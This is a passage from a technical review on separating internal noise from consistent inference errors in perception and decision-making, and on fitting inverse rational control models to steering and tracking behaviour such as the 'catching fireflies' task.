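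Some pairs of keys are quicker to press in sequence than others, so a finger habit could look like an expectation. In one test, Török and colleagues used models fitted only to the speed of correct responses to predict when people would press the wrong key. The fitted models gave the correct place the highest probability in 46% of correct trials and 18% of errors, compared with 64% and 32% for the true rule. The fitted models were better at telling errors from correct responses, so people's mistakes depended on their own expectations. The models' predictions transferred from one kind of behaviour to another, although finger habits could influence both speed and errors.

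The results of the second test are harder to explain by finger habits. On the ninth day the researchers changed the fixed sequence, and the models from the eighth day predicted the new response times much less well. On the tenth day the old and new sequences alternated every five blocks. The models from the eighth day predicted better in blocks with the old sequence, and those from the ninth day predicted better in blocks with the new one. People had apparently kept both models and switched between them, some much more clearly than others. Even a correct estimate of a person's expectations in one setting may therefore predict their behaviour badly in the next, because the person uses a different model there.

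## Deciding whether variable behaviour comes from noise or from wrong inference

People respond differently to the same situation, so even a researcher who knows which model of the world a person is using cannot predict every response. In the tracking models, this scatter comes from random error in the senses, the hand or the calculation. But a consistent mistake in the calculation can also produce scatter, if the information that goes into it varies from trial to trial. Beck, Ma, Pitkow and colleagues (2012) argue in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that such mistakes account for most of the variability in behaviour in complex tasks. If they are right, the noise parameters in a fitted model partly measure these mistakes.

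### How a consistent mistake produces scatter

Suppose an experimenter hides a target and shows two dots near it. Dot A marks the target's position with a random error of variance 1, and dot B marks it with an error of variance 4. The person points at a weighted average of the two dots. If the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, the variance of the pointing error is

$$w^2\times 1+(1-w)^2\times 4$$

The best weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which give a variance of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. Someone who thinks the dots are equally reliable gives each a weight of 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. This person adds no internal noise, since the same two dots always lead to the same answer. But a researcher who assumes that the person uses the best weights will expect a variance of 0.8, observe 1.25, and wrongly attribute the extra 0.45 to internal noise.

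Beck and colleagues use a similar example, in which a politician averages two weekly polls without knowing that one company asks 900 people and the other 100. If true support stays at 60%, the average has a week-to-week standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the best combination.

A mistaken calculation can also magnify a small amount of real noise. Beck and colleagues simulated two units that judged whether a striped patch tilted left or right. They added slight random noise to every pixel to represent noise in the eye, and this was the only source of variation in the units' responses to a given tilt. One unit used the best filter for the patch, and the other used a filter designed for stripes half as wide. When they showed both units the same tilt 100 times, the standard deviation of the second unit's responses was 54 times as large as the first's.

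In another simulation, a network of neurons combined sight and sound to locate an object. Random firing in individual neurons mattered less as the network grew, because independent errors average out. When the network gave too much weight to the less reliable sense, the extra error remained however many neurons there were. But a drop in attention or motivation, which Beck and colleagues also count as internal noise, affects many neurons at once, so the errors it causes are not independent and adding neurons would not remove them.

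"Not Noisy, Just Wrong" argues that some mistakes are unavoidable, because the brain cannot do the ideal calculation for most real problems. For example, the time needed to work out exactly which odours are present in a mixture grows exponentially with the number of possible odours. The brain has to take shortcuts, and these should cause larger errors in harder tasks.

Wrong inference could explain a puzzle about eye movements. In 2005 Leslie Osborne, Stephen Lisberger and William Bialek attributed 92% of the variability in how monkeys' eyes follow a moving target to errors in sensing its motion, leaving little for the motor system. It would be odd for neural circuits to be noisy when sensing motion but not when moving the eye. Beck and colleagues suggest that the visual system's motion filters suit natural scenes and handle the laboratory's moving dots badly, while moving an eyeball is simple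 enough to do almost perfectly. They predict that the sensory share of the variability will fall if the dots are replaced with an equally informative stimulus that suits the filters better. If that share comes from internal noise, the change should have little effect.

### Showing the same stimulus twice

The most direct way to look for a consistent mistake is to repeat a stimulus exactly, including its random parts, and compare the two responses. Psychophysicists call this a *double-pass* experiment. As *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis* (2025) sets out, if the stimulus-driven and internal parts of the variability are independent, the correlation between the two passes is

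$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_I^2}$$

where σ²_E is the variance that the stimulus causes and σ²_I is the variance from internal noise. The person who weights the dots equally points at the same place both times, so ρ is 1. Someone who uses the best weights but has internal noise of variance 0.45 has the same total variance of 1.25, but their ρ is 0.8/1.25 = 0.64.

When a person has both internal noise and wrong weights, the researcher can also estimate how much variance each adds. Suppose the total variance is 1.25 and ρ, the correlation between the person's two answers to the same stimulus, is 0.8. The stimulus then accounts for a variance of 1. Optimal weights would still give a variance of 0.8, so the wrong weights add 0.2 and internal noise adds 0.25. With two-choice answers, the researcher can estimate internal noise from how often the two answers agree and how often they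 are correct.

Disagreement between the passes shows that something other than the stimulus varied, but the amount of disagreement also depends on how the person processes the noisy signal. The two striped-patch units have the same noise in the eye, yet the one with the wrong filter would give different responses on the two passes far more often. Researchers still often treat any disagreement as a measure of internal noise. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* (2026), for example, uses response consistency this way.

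The two-dot example has the same problem if the errors arise in the senses. Suppose a flash and a click, both exactly at the target, replace the dots, and the person's vision adds an error of variance 1 and their hearing an error of variance 4. These errors differ each time the flash and click are repeated. Apart from following the target, responses on the two passes are therefore unrelated, both for the person who weights the cues equally and for the person with the best weights and internal noise. Both have a total variance of 1.25 and a ρ of zero, so the test cannot distinguish them.

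### Changing the stimulus

The researcher can still measure the weights by moving one cue. If the click comes from 1 unit to the right of the flash, the person with equal weights points 0.5 further right on average, and the person with the best weights points 0.2 further right. To decide whether the weights are wrong, the researcher also needs the variance of each sense, measured in trials with only a flash or only a click. These variances may include the effects of mistakes within one sense, such as a poor filter for the sound, so the test detects only errors in combining the senses.

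The researcher can also add known random error to the cues, for example by making the flash jump about until its total error variance rises to 4, or the click until its variance reaches 9. The person with the best weights notices the change and adjusts the weights, while the other person always weights the cues equally.

| Error variance of flash and click | Equal weights, no internal noise | Best weights, internal noise of 0.45 |
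|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 and 4 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| 1 and 9 | 2.50 | 1.35 |

When both variances are 4, equal weights happen to be right, so the mistaken person becomes the more accurate of the two. If the other person did not notice the change and kept weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their variances would be 3.17 and 1.45, which also differ from the mistaken person's.

Because researchers know exactly what error they added on each trial, they can check which parts of it influenced the response. In *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability*, Park, Lueckmann and colleagues (2016) modelled a visual tracking task using the exact stimulus fluctuations on each trial. The fluctuations explained a significant part of people's responses that a model treating them as unknown noise could not have predicted.

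### Fitting both at once

A researcher can also fit models in which a person calculates wrongly, imprecisely or both. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) recommends testing each strategy, Bayesian or otherwise, with and without random imprecision. Many earlier studies compared a perfect Bayesian only with rules of thumb, so none of their models described a person who reasoned correctly but imprecisely.

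Some fits have separate parameters for the actual noise and the noise the person assumes, as inverse rational control does with φ and θ. In *A Bayesian Attractor Model for Perceptual Decision Making* (2015), the fitted noise was larger than the noise the subjects seemed to assume, which suggests that they trusted the stimulus too much. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (2020) reports that people gave the wrong weight to clouds of dots relative to their prior expectations, and suggests that they may have allowed for their own imprecision but not for the scatter of the dots.

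These fits can find only the mistakes the researcher has thought of, and any other mistakes raise the noise estimate. Repeating the stimulus doesn't require a list of possible mistakes, so the two methods work well together.

### Evidence that the calculation is imprecise

*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) used both methods. People saw a sequence of 2 to 16 striped patches, about three a second, and decided which of two or three "decks" the sequence came from. Each deck favoured a particular orientation, but so weakly that one patch gave little evidence. The ideal solution is to add up the evidence from every patch and choose the deck with the highest total.

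Drugowitsch and colleagues compared three sources of noise. The effect of noise in seeing a patch depends on the patch's orientation. Noise in weighing and adding the evidence enters with every patch, whatever its orientation. Noise in choosing an answer enters only once, so it should not grow with the length of the sequence. Among the 22 people analysed in the first experiment, variability rose almost in proportion to the number of patches, which rules out the choice stage as the main source. If poor sight alone explained the data, people's orientation thresholds would have to be about 19 degrees with two decks and 23 degrees with three, although the patches were the same.

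In a second experiment, 17 people sometimes had to classify only the last patch, which gave a direct measure of how well they saw it. Their threshold was 2.4 degrees, whereas explaining their choices about whole sequences would require a threshold of 21 degrees. In a model with all three kinds of noise, imperfect inference accounted for 89% of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

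The review *Noise in Cognition* (2025) notes that a consistent miscalculation could also explain such results. A third experiment therefore showed 18 people each sequence again later, without telling them. Their answers agreed more often than random errors alone would produce, but far from always. Consistent mistakes accounted for 33% of the excess variability with two decks and 37% with three. For example, people gave too much weight to the most recent patches and to orientations near vertical and horizontal. The other two thirds or so was unrepeatable, and with two decks people lost 29% of the information in every patch to this random variability.

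This is strong evidence against the idea that mistakes explain nearly all the variability, at least in this task. The patches were clear, so there was little sensory noise for a mistaken calculation to magnify. It is weaker evidence about the tasks Beck and colleagues mainly had in mind, such as recognising objects or controlling an arm, which require much rougher shortcuts than adding up evidence from a few clear patterns. The two-thirds figure is also an upper limit on pure noise, because a person whose method drifts between the two showings also gives inconsistent answers, though Drugowitsch and colleagues looked for slow drifts and found no sign of them.

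Benjamin Chin and Johannes Burge reached a similar conclusion about vision. They had people judge speed from films based on natural images and found, according to the 2025 stereopsis study, that differences in people's efficiency come almost entirely from internal noise. Beck and colleagues would expect the visual system to handle such images well, so this result leaves open their prediction about dots and better-suited patterns.

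Recent work on choices under uncertainty suggests that a smaller share of mistakes are consistent. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) had 65 people choose between two slot machines with different average payouts. The computer dictated the first four plays, and the person then had either one or six free choices. Every game came up twice, several minutes apart, with the same four dictated plays and payouts. If a person picks the machine that has paid less purely at random, with probability *p*, their first free choices in the two games should differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 32% when *p* is 20%. If the payouts fully determined the choice, the two choices would never differ.

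People fell between the two in every condition. Wang and Wilson estimate that the displayed payouts determined at least 14% of the variability and that up to 86% was random. These are bounds because the repeated games matched only in what people saw, so a choice that changed because of the previous game would be counted as random. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026), which compares noise in decisions with noise in confidence judgements, lists several such causes, including effects of earlier trials, changes in arousal and shifts in criterion.

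Both kinds of variability rose in proportion when people had six choices to come instead of one, which made trying the less familiar machine more worthwhile. Some of the randomness may therefore be useful. Wyart and Charles Findling extended the idea of computation noise to learning from rewards, where a person may update an option's value slightly wrongly after each outcome. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* (2023) fits this learning noise separately from the randomness of choice. Under unexpected uncertainty, people chose more variably but learned more precisely. If precision adjusts to the situation, a noise parameter fitted in one condition may not hold in another.

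### Errors in using a prior

Computation noise also seems to affect how people combine a prior with what they sense. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, removed the need to learn or remember the prior by displaying it on every trial. A hundred dots along a line showed where the target might be, and another dot gave a noisy cue to its position. Twenty-four people moved a cursor to their best guess. Their chance of success averaged 87% of the best achievable. They did as well with two-peaked priors as with Gaussian ones (89% for both in the test sessions), so earlier difficulties with complicated priors probably came from learning them.

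The researchers compared 24 models that combined several sources of error. For most people, the best model included both mistaken inference and noise. These people misjudged how reliable the cues were, and models that assumed they used the correct values did much worse. People also estimated the width of each displayed prior with a typical error of nearly half its true value. Their decisions varied at random too, usually by about 15% of the variance of their remaining uncertainty (range 7% to 55%). Noise in seeing the cue's position added little.

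Acerbi and colleagues do not know whether the random part of the decision arises in the inference or in the choice of action, and they mention that imperfect calculations might magnify neural noise. A mistake that none of the 24 models contained could also have raised the estimate of this randomness. Showing people identical trials twice would put a limit on how much such a mistake could have raised it.

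### Whether people allow for their own noise

Noise and wrong inference can also occur together, when a person's calculations are noisy and the person doesn't know it. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, asked people to judge the average orientation of several striped patches. They conclude that people allow for noise in seeing the patches but are blind to the noise they add when combining them. Remington, Parks and Jazayeri (2018), in *Late Bayesian inference in mental transformations*, found the opposite in other tasks. When a task required more complicated mental steps, people's answers moved further towards what they expected, as they should if people know these steps are unreliable.

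The two results may differ because the tasks did, and it matters which one applies to tracking. A controller lowers its gain in response to noise in its own estimate only if it models that noise. If it doesn't, we could not infer the noise from its gain.

### What this means for a fitted control model

The subjective actor model allows for wrong beliefs about how the target moves, so fitting it can detect that kind of mistake. Mistakes that the model leaves out inflate the estimates of σ, action variability or, if the model includes it, internal noise. Suppose a person locates a blob by giving equal weight to two parts of its image, with error variances of 1 and 4. The fit will return a σ² of 1.25, which is 0.45 more than the best weighting would give. The person will make the same mistake in a forced-choice test with the same blob, so agreement between the two tasks cannot reveal it. Treating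 the mistake as noise doesn't affect predictions about that blob, but equal weighting might work better for a blob of a different shape, and σ would then be lower even if that blob was no easier to locate in principle.

Repeating the target's path is a limited test for telling noise from wrong inference, because a false belief can also make tracking less repeatable. The tracker from the earlier example has a perceptual noise variance of 6 and believes that the target's step variance is 3 when it is 1, which makes their Kalman gain 1/2 instead of 1/3. A second person has the same perceptual noise, the correct belief and a gain of 1/3, but internal noise with a variance of 0.185 enters their estimate on each step. Both people have an error variance of 2.33.

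If both people follow the same path twice, the part of their error that comes from lagging behind the target repeats. The mistaken person follows quickly and lags little, so their repeatable error has a variance of only 0.33, and the correlation between their errors on the two passes is 0.14. For the second person, the variance is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.34. A researcher who took low consistency as a sign of internal noise would wrongly attribute that noise to the mistaken person. That person is inconsistent because they trust their senses too much and let more sensory error into their estimate.

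Changing the size of the target's steps distinguishes the two people, provided the second learns the new step size and the first keeps the old belief. If the step variance rises to 3, the first person's belief becomes correct and their error variance is 3.00, compared with 3.25 for the second. If it falls to 0.2, the first person still reacts to every small change and has an error variance of 2.07, while the second responds more slowly and reaches 1.61. In this simple case, the trajectory likelihood could also distinguish them without a new condition, because one follows the target faster than the other. That works because the subjective actor model allows for a false belief about step size. If the researcher had fitted only models that assume people know the true step size, the best of them would have attributed the wrong amount of noise to the first person and wrongly predicted how their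 tracking would change with smaller steps.

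## Fitting agents in nonlinear tasks

The LQG equations give the exact probability of the recorded path when a person follows a blob on a screen. Most natural behaviour does not fit their assumptions of linear dynamics and quadratic costs. An animal walking to a remembered place, for example, turns as well as moves forward, and gets food only if it arrives. To infer beliefs from such behaviour, researchers have to approximate the agent's policy, the likelihood or both.

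### Steering to a target that has disappeared

The standard task, "catching fireflies", takes place in virtual reality. A target appears briefly at a random place on the ground, then disappears. The subject steers there with a joystick that controls forward and turning speed, and gets a reward for stopping close enough to where the target was. Pieces of texture on the ground keep vanishing and reappearing, so they stream past as the subject moves but cannot serve as landmarks. This streaming, called *optic flow*, is a noisy cue to the subject's speed but not to its position. The subject has to estimate its position by adding up its speed over time, and grows less certain of it as it goes.

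The task comes from experiments on real subjects. In *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias*, Lakshminarasimhan, Petsalis and colleagues (2018) had people navigate by optic flow to study why they misjudge how far they have gone. *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration* describes a later version in which people steered by sight, their sense of balance or both. Kwon and colleagues chose the task to test their method because it demands an internal model but is simple enough for animals to learn.

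A false belief about the joystick is enough to make someone miss the target. Suppose the target is 4 metres away and the joystick moves the person at 1 metre per second, but they believe it moves them at 1.25. If they ignored the optic flow, they would stop after 3.2 metres. If they gave the flow and their belief equal weight, they would estimate their speed at 1.125 metres per second and stop after about 3.6 metres. Someone who understood the joystick but was in a hurry might stop in the same place, so here too it is hard to separate beliefs from costs.

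The LQG model does not fit this task, because the direction of each step depends on the subject's heading. Someone who moves at 1 metre per second for two seconds with their heading off by 5 degrees ends up 17 centimetres to one side. Doubling both the speed and the heading error puts them 70 centimetres to one side, which is four times as far, whereas in a linear system it would only double the distance.

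The reward isn't quadratic either, since a near miss earns nothing. Suppose an agent walks without optic flow, so that the variance of its position grows by 1/16 of a square metre per step, and has to stop within half a metre of the target. Its chance of success is 68% if the target is 4 steps away and 38% if it is 16 steps away. If each step costs 3% of the reward's value, the nearer target is worth 0.56 on average and the farther one −0.10, so the agent should ignore the farther one. An LQG agent would set off for both, because under a quadratic cost this uncertainty adds the same amount to the expected cost whatever the agent does. In a 2019 version of Kwon and colleagues' work, by Saurabh Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, simulated agents learned to ignore distant targets in a one-dimensional form of the task.

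### Foraging with beliefs sorted into bins

The first version of inverse rational control avoided these difficulties by using a task in which almost everything is discrete. In Wu and colleagues' task, a forager is at one of three places and chooses among a few actions. It is uncertain only whether each of the two boxes holds food, so its belief consists of two probabilities.

Each colour the forager sees changes its estimate of the chance that a box contains food. The five colours follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin, with a bias of 0.6 in one state of the box and 0.4 in the other. The reddest colour is about five times as likely when there is food as when there is none, so seeing it would raise an estimate of 50% to 84%.

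Because a probability can take any value from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Wu and colleagues therefore sort the probability for each box into a fixed number of bins, arguing that an animal probably can't tell 70% confidence from 80%. Standard methods can then compute the value *Q* of every action for every combination of bins and location.

A perfectly rational forager would always choose the action with the highest *Q*. This would make fitting almost impossible, because a single suboptimal action would give the whole recording a probability of zero, and a small change in θ would usually leave that probability unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore use a *softmax* policy, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*^(*Q*/τ). The *temperature* τ controls how often the forager chooses a worse action. With τ at 0.2, as in their simulation, a forager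 choosing between actions worth 1.0 and 0.8 picks the better one 73% of the time.

They fit θ by expectation-maximisation, the alternating procedure that the 2026 conference abstract applied to tracking. Given the current θ, the program calculates how probable each bin was at each moment. If the forager crossed to box 2 and pressed the button, for example, the bins that represent a belief that food was likely there become more probable. The program then adjusts θ to make the recorded actions and the changes of belief more probable. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, though the procedure may stop at a local peak. Wu and colleagues also derived an exact formula for how *Q* changes with θ, which the program uses to determine which way to adjust θ.

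Dividing beliefs into bins does not work for steering. The agent has to keep track of two position coordinates, a heading, a forward speed and a turning speed. A Gaussian belief about these five quantities has 5 means and 15 variances and covariances, and ten bins for each of these 20 numbers would make 10²⁰ combinations. The actions are also continuous, so a program could not simply compare them one by one.

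### One network for every agent

Kwon and colleagues replace the table of values with two neural networks. The *actor* takes a belief and a set of parameters θ and returns an action. The *critic* takes the belief, θ and an action, and estimates *Q*. Because θ is an input, one pair of networks can represent the policies of all agents in the family. This amortized policy is like the network that Straub and Niehues later trained for single decisions, but it applies to tasks in which each action affects the next.

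Training consists of simulated trials. At the start of each trial, the program draws a new θ at random and places a new target. Then it repeats the following steps until the trial ends:

1. The actor chooses an action from the current belief and θ.
2. The simulated world moves to a new state, following the dynamics that θ describes, and pays out any reward.
3. The program adjusts the critic to bring its estimate of *Q* closer to the reward received plus the value it now expects from the next step.
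4. It adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic values more highly.
5. It draws a noisy observation of the new state and updates the belief.

This training method is called *deep deterministic policy gradient*. Kwon and colleagues used networks with 128 units per hidden layer and trained them on batches of 64 steps from a memory of a million earlier steps. Each simulated agent trains in a world where its own beliefs are true. For example, an agent that believes the joystick is fast learns to steer with a fast joystick, so its policy is rational for its model. The researcher places this policy in a world with different parameters φ only when fitting data.

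The belief update in the last step uses an *extended Kalman filter*. An ordinary Kalman filter needs linear dynamics, so the extended version uses a linear approximation around the current best estimate. If an agent walks 4 metres and thinks it is facing straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the filter gives a forward distance of 4 metres and a sideways uncertainty of 0.40 metres, close to the exact values of 3.98 and 0.40. With a heading uncertainty of 0.5 radians, the filter gives 4 and 2.0 metres, while the exact values are 3.5 and 1.8, and the true belief is spread along an arc. Kwon and colleagues compared the filter with more flexible *particle filters*, which represent a belief by many weighted guesses, and found the approximation reasonable for this task.

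### Fitting the trained agents to behaviour

Once the networks are ready, the researcher no longer has to solve a control problem for each candidate θ. The subject's sensations are still hidden, and Kwon and colleagues deal with them by *Monte Carlo expectation-maximisation*, in which random samples stand in for the average over everything the subject might have sensed. The program starts from a random θ and imagines 50 sequences of sensations for each recorded trajectory. It runs the Kalman filter on each sequence, to find what the agent would have believed, and computes

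$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{l}\sum_{t}\left[\ln O\!\left(o_t^{(l)}\mid s_t;\theta\right)+\ln\pi\!\left(a_t\mid b_t^{(l)};\theta\right)\right]$$

where *l* numbers the imagined sequences. The second term is high if an agent with those beliefs would have made the recorded movements. The program then changes θ slightly in the direction that increases the sum, imagines new sensations and repeats until the sum stops rising. Kwon and colleagues describe the policy as deterministic, but the second term is finite only if the policy allows some scatter around the actor's choice.

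Kwon and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents with 500 trajectories, each of 5 to 15 steps. This is a realistic amount of data, since subjects repeat the task hundreds of times. The estimates closely matched the true values of a reward function parameter and of the forward and turning gains, which are the agent's beliefs about how strongly the joystick acts. The error in the two gains was roughly 3% with ten trajectories and 1% with a hundred, falling about as one over the square root of the number of trajectories. They did not compare their method with another, because they knew of none that solved the same problem.

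The 2019 version also compared the beliefs inferred for a simulated agent with its actual beliefs. The two matched closely, including on the agent's uncertainty about its position.

### Which sensations to imagine

Expectation-maximisation requires estimating what the subject probably sensed from both where it was and what it did. For example, a subject that suddenly veered left probably sensed that it had drifted to the right. The equations of Kwon and colleagues include this information from actions, but their step-by-step algorithm does not use it, because it draws each sensation from the observation model *O*(*o* | *s*; θ), which depends only on the state.

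To see what difference this makes, suppose there were only two equally likely sensations, and the recorded action had a probability of 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. The probability of the action is the average, 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. Averaging the logarithms gives −0.92, which is lower. By *Jensen's inequality*, the average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average:

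$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{o\sim O}\Big[\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid b_t;\theta)\Big]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim O}\Big[\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid b_t;\theta)\Big]$$

The left side is the log-likelihood, apart from terms that do not involve θ. The right side is the log policy averaged over sensations drawn from the observation model, so it is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound can peak at a different θ from the log-likelihood, so maximising it can give a different estimate.

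Consider a person who aims at the point where they sense a target, with a perceptual variance of 1 and an action variance of 1. Their responses scatter around the target with a variance of 2. If the researcher knows the action variance, the likelihood is highest when the perceptual variance is set to 1, the correct value. Suppose the researcher instead averages the log policy over imagined sensations, drawn with perceptual variance σ². The errors in these sensations are unrelated to the person's real errors, so the mean squared gap between response and imagined sensation is 2 + σ². The average log policy is highest when this gap is smallest, so the estimated perceptual variance is zero instead of 1.

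In the steering task, σ also determines how much the agent relies on its senses, and this can reverse the bias. Suppose an agent with a prior variance of 1 combines its prior with one sensation. Sensory error adds a variance of 0.16 to its estimate when σ² is 1/4, 0.25 when σ² is 1, and 0.16 when σ² is 4, because the agent then largely ignores what it senses. The bound penalises this added variance, so the fit may favour a σ that is too low or too high.

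The term ln *O* ought to correct this, since in proper expectation-maximisation it carries much of the information about noise. Suppose the researcher in the pointing example starts with a guess of 4 for the perceptual variance. If the researcher draws sensations given the person's responses, the squared errors of the draws average 2.08, which becomes the new guess. The next guess is 1.59, and the sequence converges to the true value of 1. If the researcher draws from the observation model instead, the squared errors average 4, so the estimate stays at its starting value whatever the person's responses.

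It could also do harm. A program can produce a sensation by multiplying a standard random number by σ and adding the true state. If the gradient passes through that step, ln *O* reduces to −ln σ plus a constant, which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With 500 trajectories of about ten steps, halving σ would raise the sum by about 3,500 for each quantity the subject senses, while a rise of 2 in a log-likelihood is usually enough to count as evidence. Kwon and colleagues do not specify how their program handles this step. Their plots of recovered values show the two gains and the reward parameter but not the sensory noise, so the good results there don't show whether this problem occurred.

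The gain estimates are probably safer, because a false belief about the joystick changes the agent's average stopping place as well as the scatter around it. The bound is also close to the likelihood when sensory noise is small. In the pointing example, it falls short by 0.65 per response when the perceptual variance is 1, and by about 0.005 when it is 0.01. The 2019 version used only the most probable sensation at each step, the one with no error, so it would attribute all scatter from the senses to the policy.

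The remedy is to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Hardly any randomly drawn sequence of sensations would explain every action in a long trajectory, so the researcher would discard poor sequences along the way and copy good ones, as a particle filter does. With trajectories of 5 to 15 steps, the computation should be manageable.

### Linearising around the recorded path

The 2023 method of Straub, Schultheis, Koeppl and Rothkopf keeps a running Gaussian guess of the subject's estimate, as in the tracking models, and averages over the sensations by formula instead of using imagined ones. Because the task is nonlinear, they recompute the matrices *F* and *G* at every step from the slopes of the task's equations at the current point, instead of keeping them fixed.

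For example, a person moving at 1 metre per second with a recorded heading of 30 degrees shifts 5.00 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second. At 33 degrees the shift would be 5.45 centimetres, and the straight-line approximation around 30 degrees gives the same value to two decimal places. At 60 degrees the shift would be 8.66 centimetres, but the approximation gives 9.53. The method therefore works well as long as the person's belief about their heading stays close to their true heading.

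The control gains come from *iterative LQG*, which Todorov and Weiwei Li developed for nonlinear movements. It usually starts from a guessed path, linearises the task around it, solves the resulting LQG problem, simulates the new policy to get a better path, and repeats until the path stops changing. Because the researcher already has the path that the subject took, Straub and Koeppl linearise around that path and solve the LQG problem once per candidate θ. Linearising also requires the subject's actions, such as the torques at the joints, which no one recorded. They estimate each action as the one that would have produced the observed movement without noise, and use these estimates only for the linearisation. In the reaching task below, two other methods that solved the control problem in full gave very similar parameter estimates, so the shortcut seems to lose little accuracy.

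They tested it on four simulated tasks: reaching with a two-joint arm, walking to a target, swinging up a pendulum, and balancing a pole on a cart. For each task, they drew 100 sets of parameters, simulated 50 trajectories per set, and estimated the control cost, the cost of still moving at the end, the motor noise and the perceptual noise. They compared it with *maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent sees the state exactly and chooses its actions partly at random, favouring those with lower cost.

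| Task | Median error, local linearisation | Median error, maximum causal entropy | Average time per fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 11% | 93% | 140 s |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% | 64 s |
| Pendulum | 12% | 221% | 31 s |
| Cart and pole | 41% | 382% | 115 s |

The errors are relative to the true values. The comparison method could not represent sensory noise, so it was bound to estimate that parameter badly, and its errors mostly reflect the importance of modelling what the agent cannot see. For the new method, an error of 31% in the walking task is small enough to tell a person who sees well from one who sees poorly, but may be too large for comparing two similar people. The walking task is also easier than catching fireflies, because the agent keeps receiving noisy observations of the target's distance and direction.

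### Liking the light or needing it

In the steering and tracking tasks, the subject's sensory noise is the same wherever it goes. If an agent can sense better by moving, its behaviour is ambiguous in a new way, because it may go somewhere for the information or because it likes being there. Straub and Koeppl study this in the *light-dark domain*, a standard problem in robotics. An agent has to reach a target in a partly dark room, and the error in its sense of its own position has a standard deviation of σ times its distance from a light. With σ at 0.2, the standard deviation is 1 when the agent is 5 units from the light and 0.2 when it is 1 unit away. The best policy is to walk towards the light first, even if this means moving away from the target, and to approach the target once the agent knows its own position.

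They simulated such an agent with no preference for the light itself, then fitted a model in which the agent might have one. Their method correctly attributed the detour to poor sight in the dark. The comparison method, which assumes that agents always know where they are, attributed it to a preference for the bright side of the room.

The fuller test, over 100 sets of parameters, was less clear-cut. The new method estimated perceptual noise fairly accurately, while the comparison method failed completely. But the two methods' estimates of the liking for light were comparable, and the new method's estimates of the target's position were more variable. So the new method reliably detects poor sight, but its advantage in measuring the liking for light is less certain.

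The result also depends on the controller. Straub and Koeppl used a form of iterative LQG that takes into account how uncertain the agent expects to be. With the simpler form, the agent plans as if it will always know where it is, so it goes to the light only if it prefers being there. A researcher who fitted the simpler controller would infer a preference for light in anyone who made the detour, even if the model of the senses were correct.

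### Choosing between the two methods

No one has run both methods on the same data, so their accuracy can't be compared directly. Kwon and colleagues report errors of 1 to 3% for beliefs about the joystick, which shift the whole path, whereas costs and noise levels have subtler effects.

| | Kwon and colleagues | Straub and Koeppl |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One network for all θ, after a long training | A new approximate solution for each θ |
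| Recordings needed | States and actions | States only |
| Reward or cost | Anything a simulation can score | Smooth costs |
| End of a trial | When the agent stops | After a fixed number of steps |
| Parameters in the recovery tests | Two gains and a reward parameter | Two costs and two noise levels |
| Time per fit | Not reported | 31 to 140 seconds |

The network suits the firefly task better. The joystick provides the actions, the subject decides when to stop, and the reward is all or nothing, so the linearised method would have to smooth it. Training the network takes a lot of computation but happens only once, which is useful when there are many subjects or when the researcher wants a full posterior. Local linearisation is simpler for reaching, where the muscle commands are unknown and the movement has a set duration, and it needs no training.

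Only Kwon and colleagues tested whether their method recovers beliefs about the dynamics. Straub and Koeppl's method allows the parameters of the agent's dynamics to be unknown, but they tested it on agents that understood how the task worked. It needs to be tested on agents with false beliefs about the dynamics before anyone uses it to look for such beliefs.

Both methods assume Gaussian beliefs. Someone who caught only a glimpse of a firefly might think it was either far to the left or far to the right. A Gaussian belief would put the most probable position in the middle, where the person is sure the firefly was not, and the model would predict that they go there. Straub and Koeppl suggest particle-based methods for such cases. They also doubt that their method would work with many parameters, because the search could get stuck and different combinations of parameters might explain the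 data equally well.

*Simulation-based inference* avoids computing the likelihood. The researcher draws many values of θ, simulates behaviour for each, and trains a second network to estimate which values of θ probably produced a given recording. This allows beliefs of any shape, and an amortized policy makes the simulations fast. However, the second network can assign high confidence to the wrong values of θ when a subject behaves unlike any of the simulated agents.

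The published recovery tests simulate subjects with the same approximation they use for fitting, or a close variant, so they can miss its errors. In the 2019 version of the steering work, the simulated subjects used the same trained policy as the fitted agents. If the network steered badly for some θ, subject and model would make the same mistakes and the test would still succeed. Straub and Koeppl likewise generated their data with iterative LQG and fitted them with a version of it. A real monkey does not share the network's errors, so fitting would change θ to account for the difference. Researchers can estimate the size of this problem by training a second pair of networks from a different random start, simulating subjects with one pair and fitting them with the other.

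## What the fits have shown about steering in monkeys and people

People doing the firefly task consistently steer well past the target. *Increased variability but intact integration during visual navigation in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Noel, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2020) puts the average overshoot in the 2018 experiment by Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues at 19% of the distance and 78% of the angle. Someone whose target was 4 metres away and 20 degrees to the right would typically stop 4.8 metres away, at 36 degrees.

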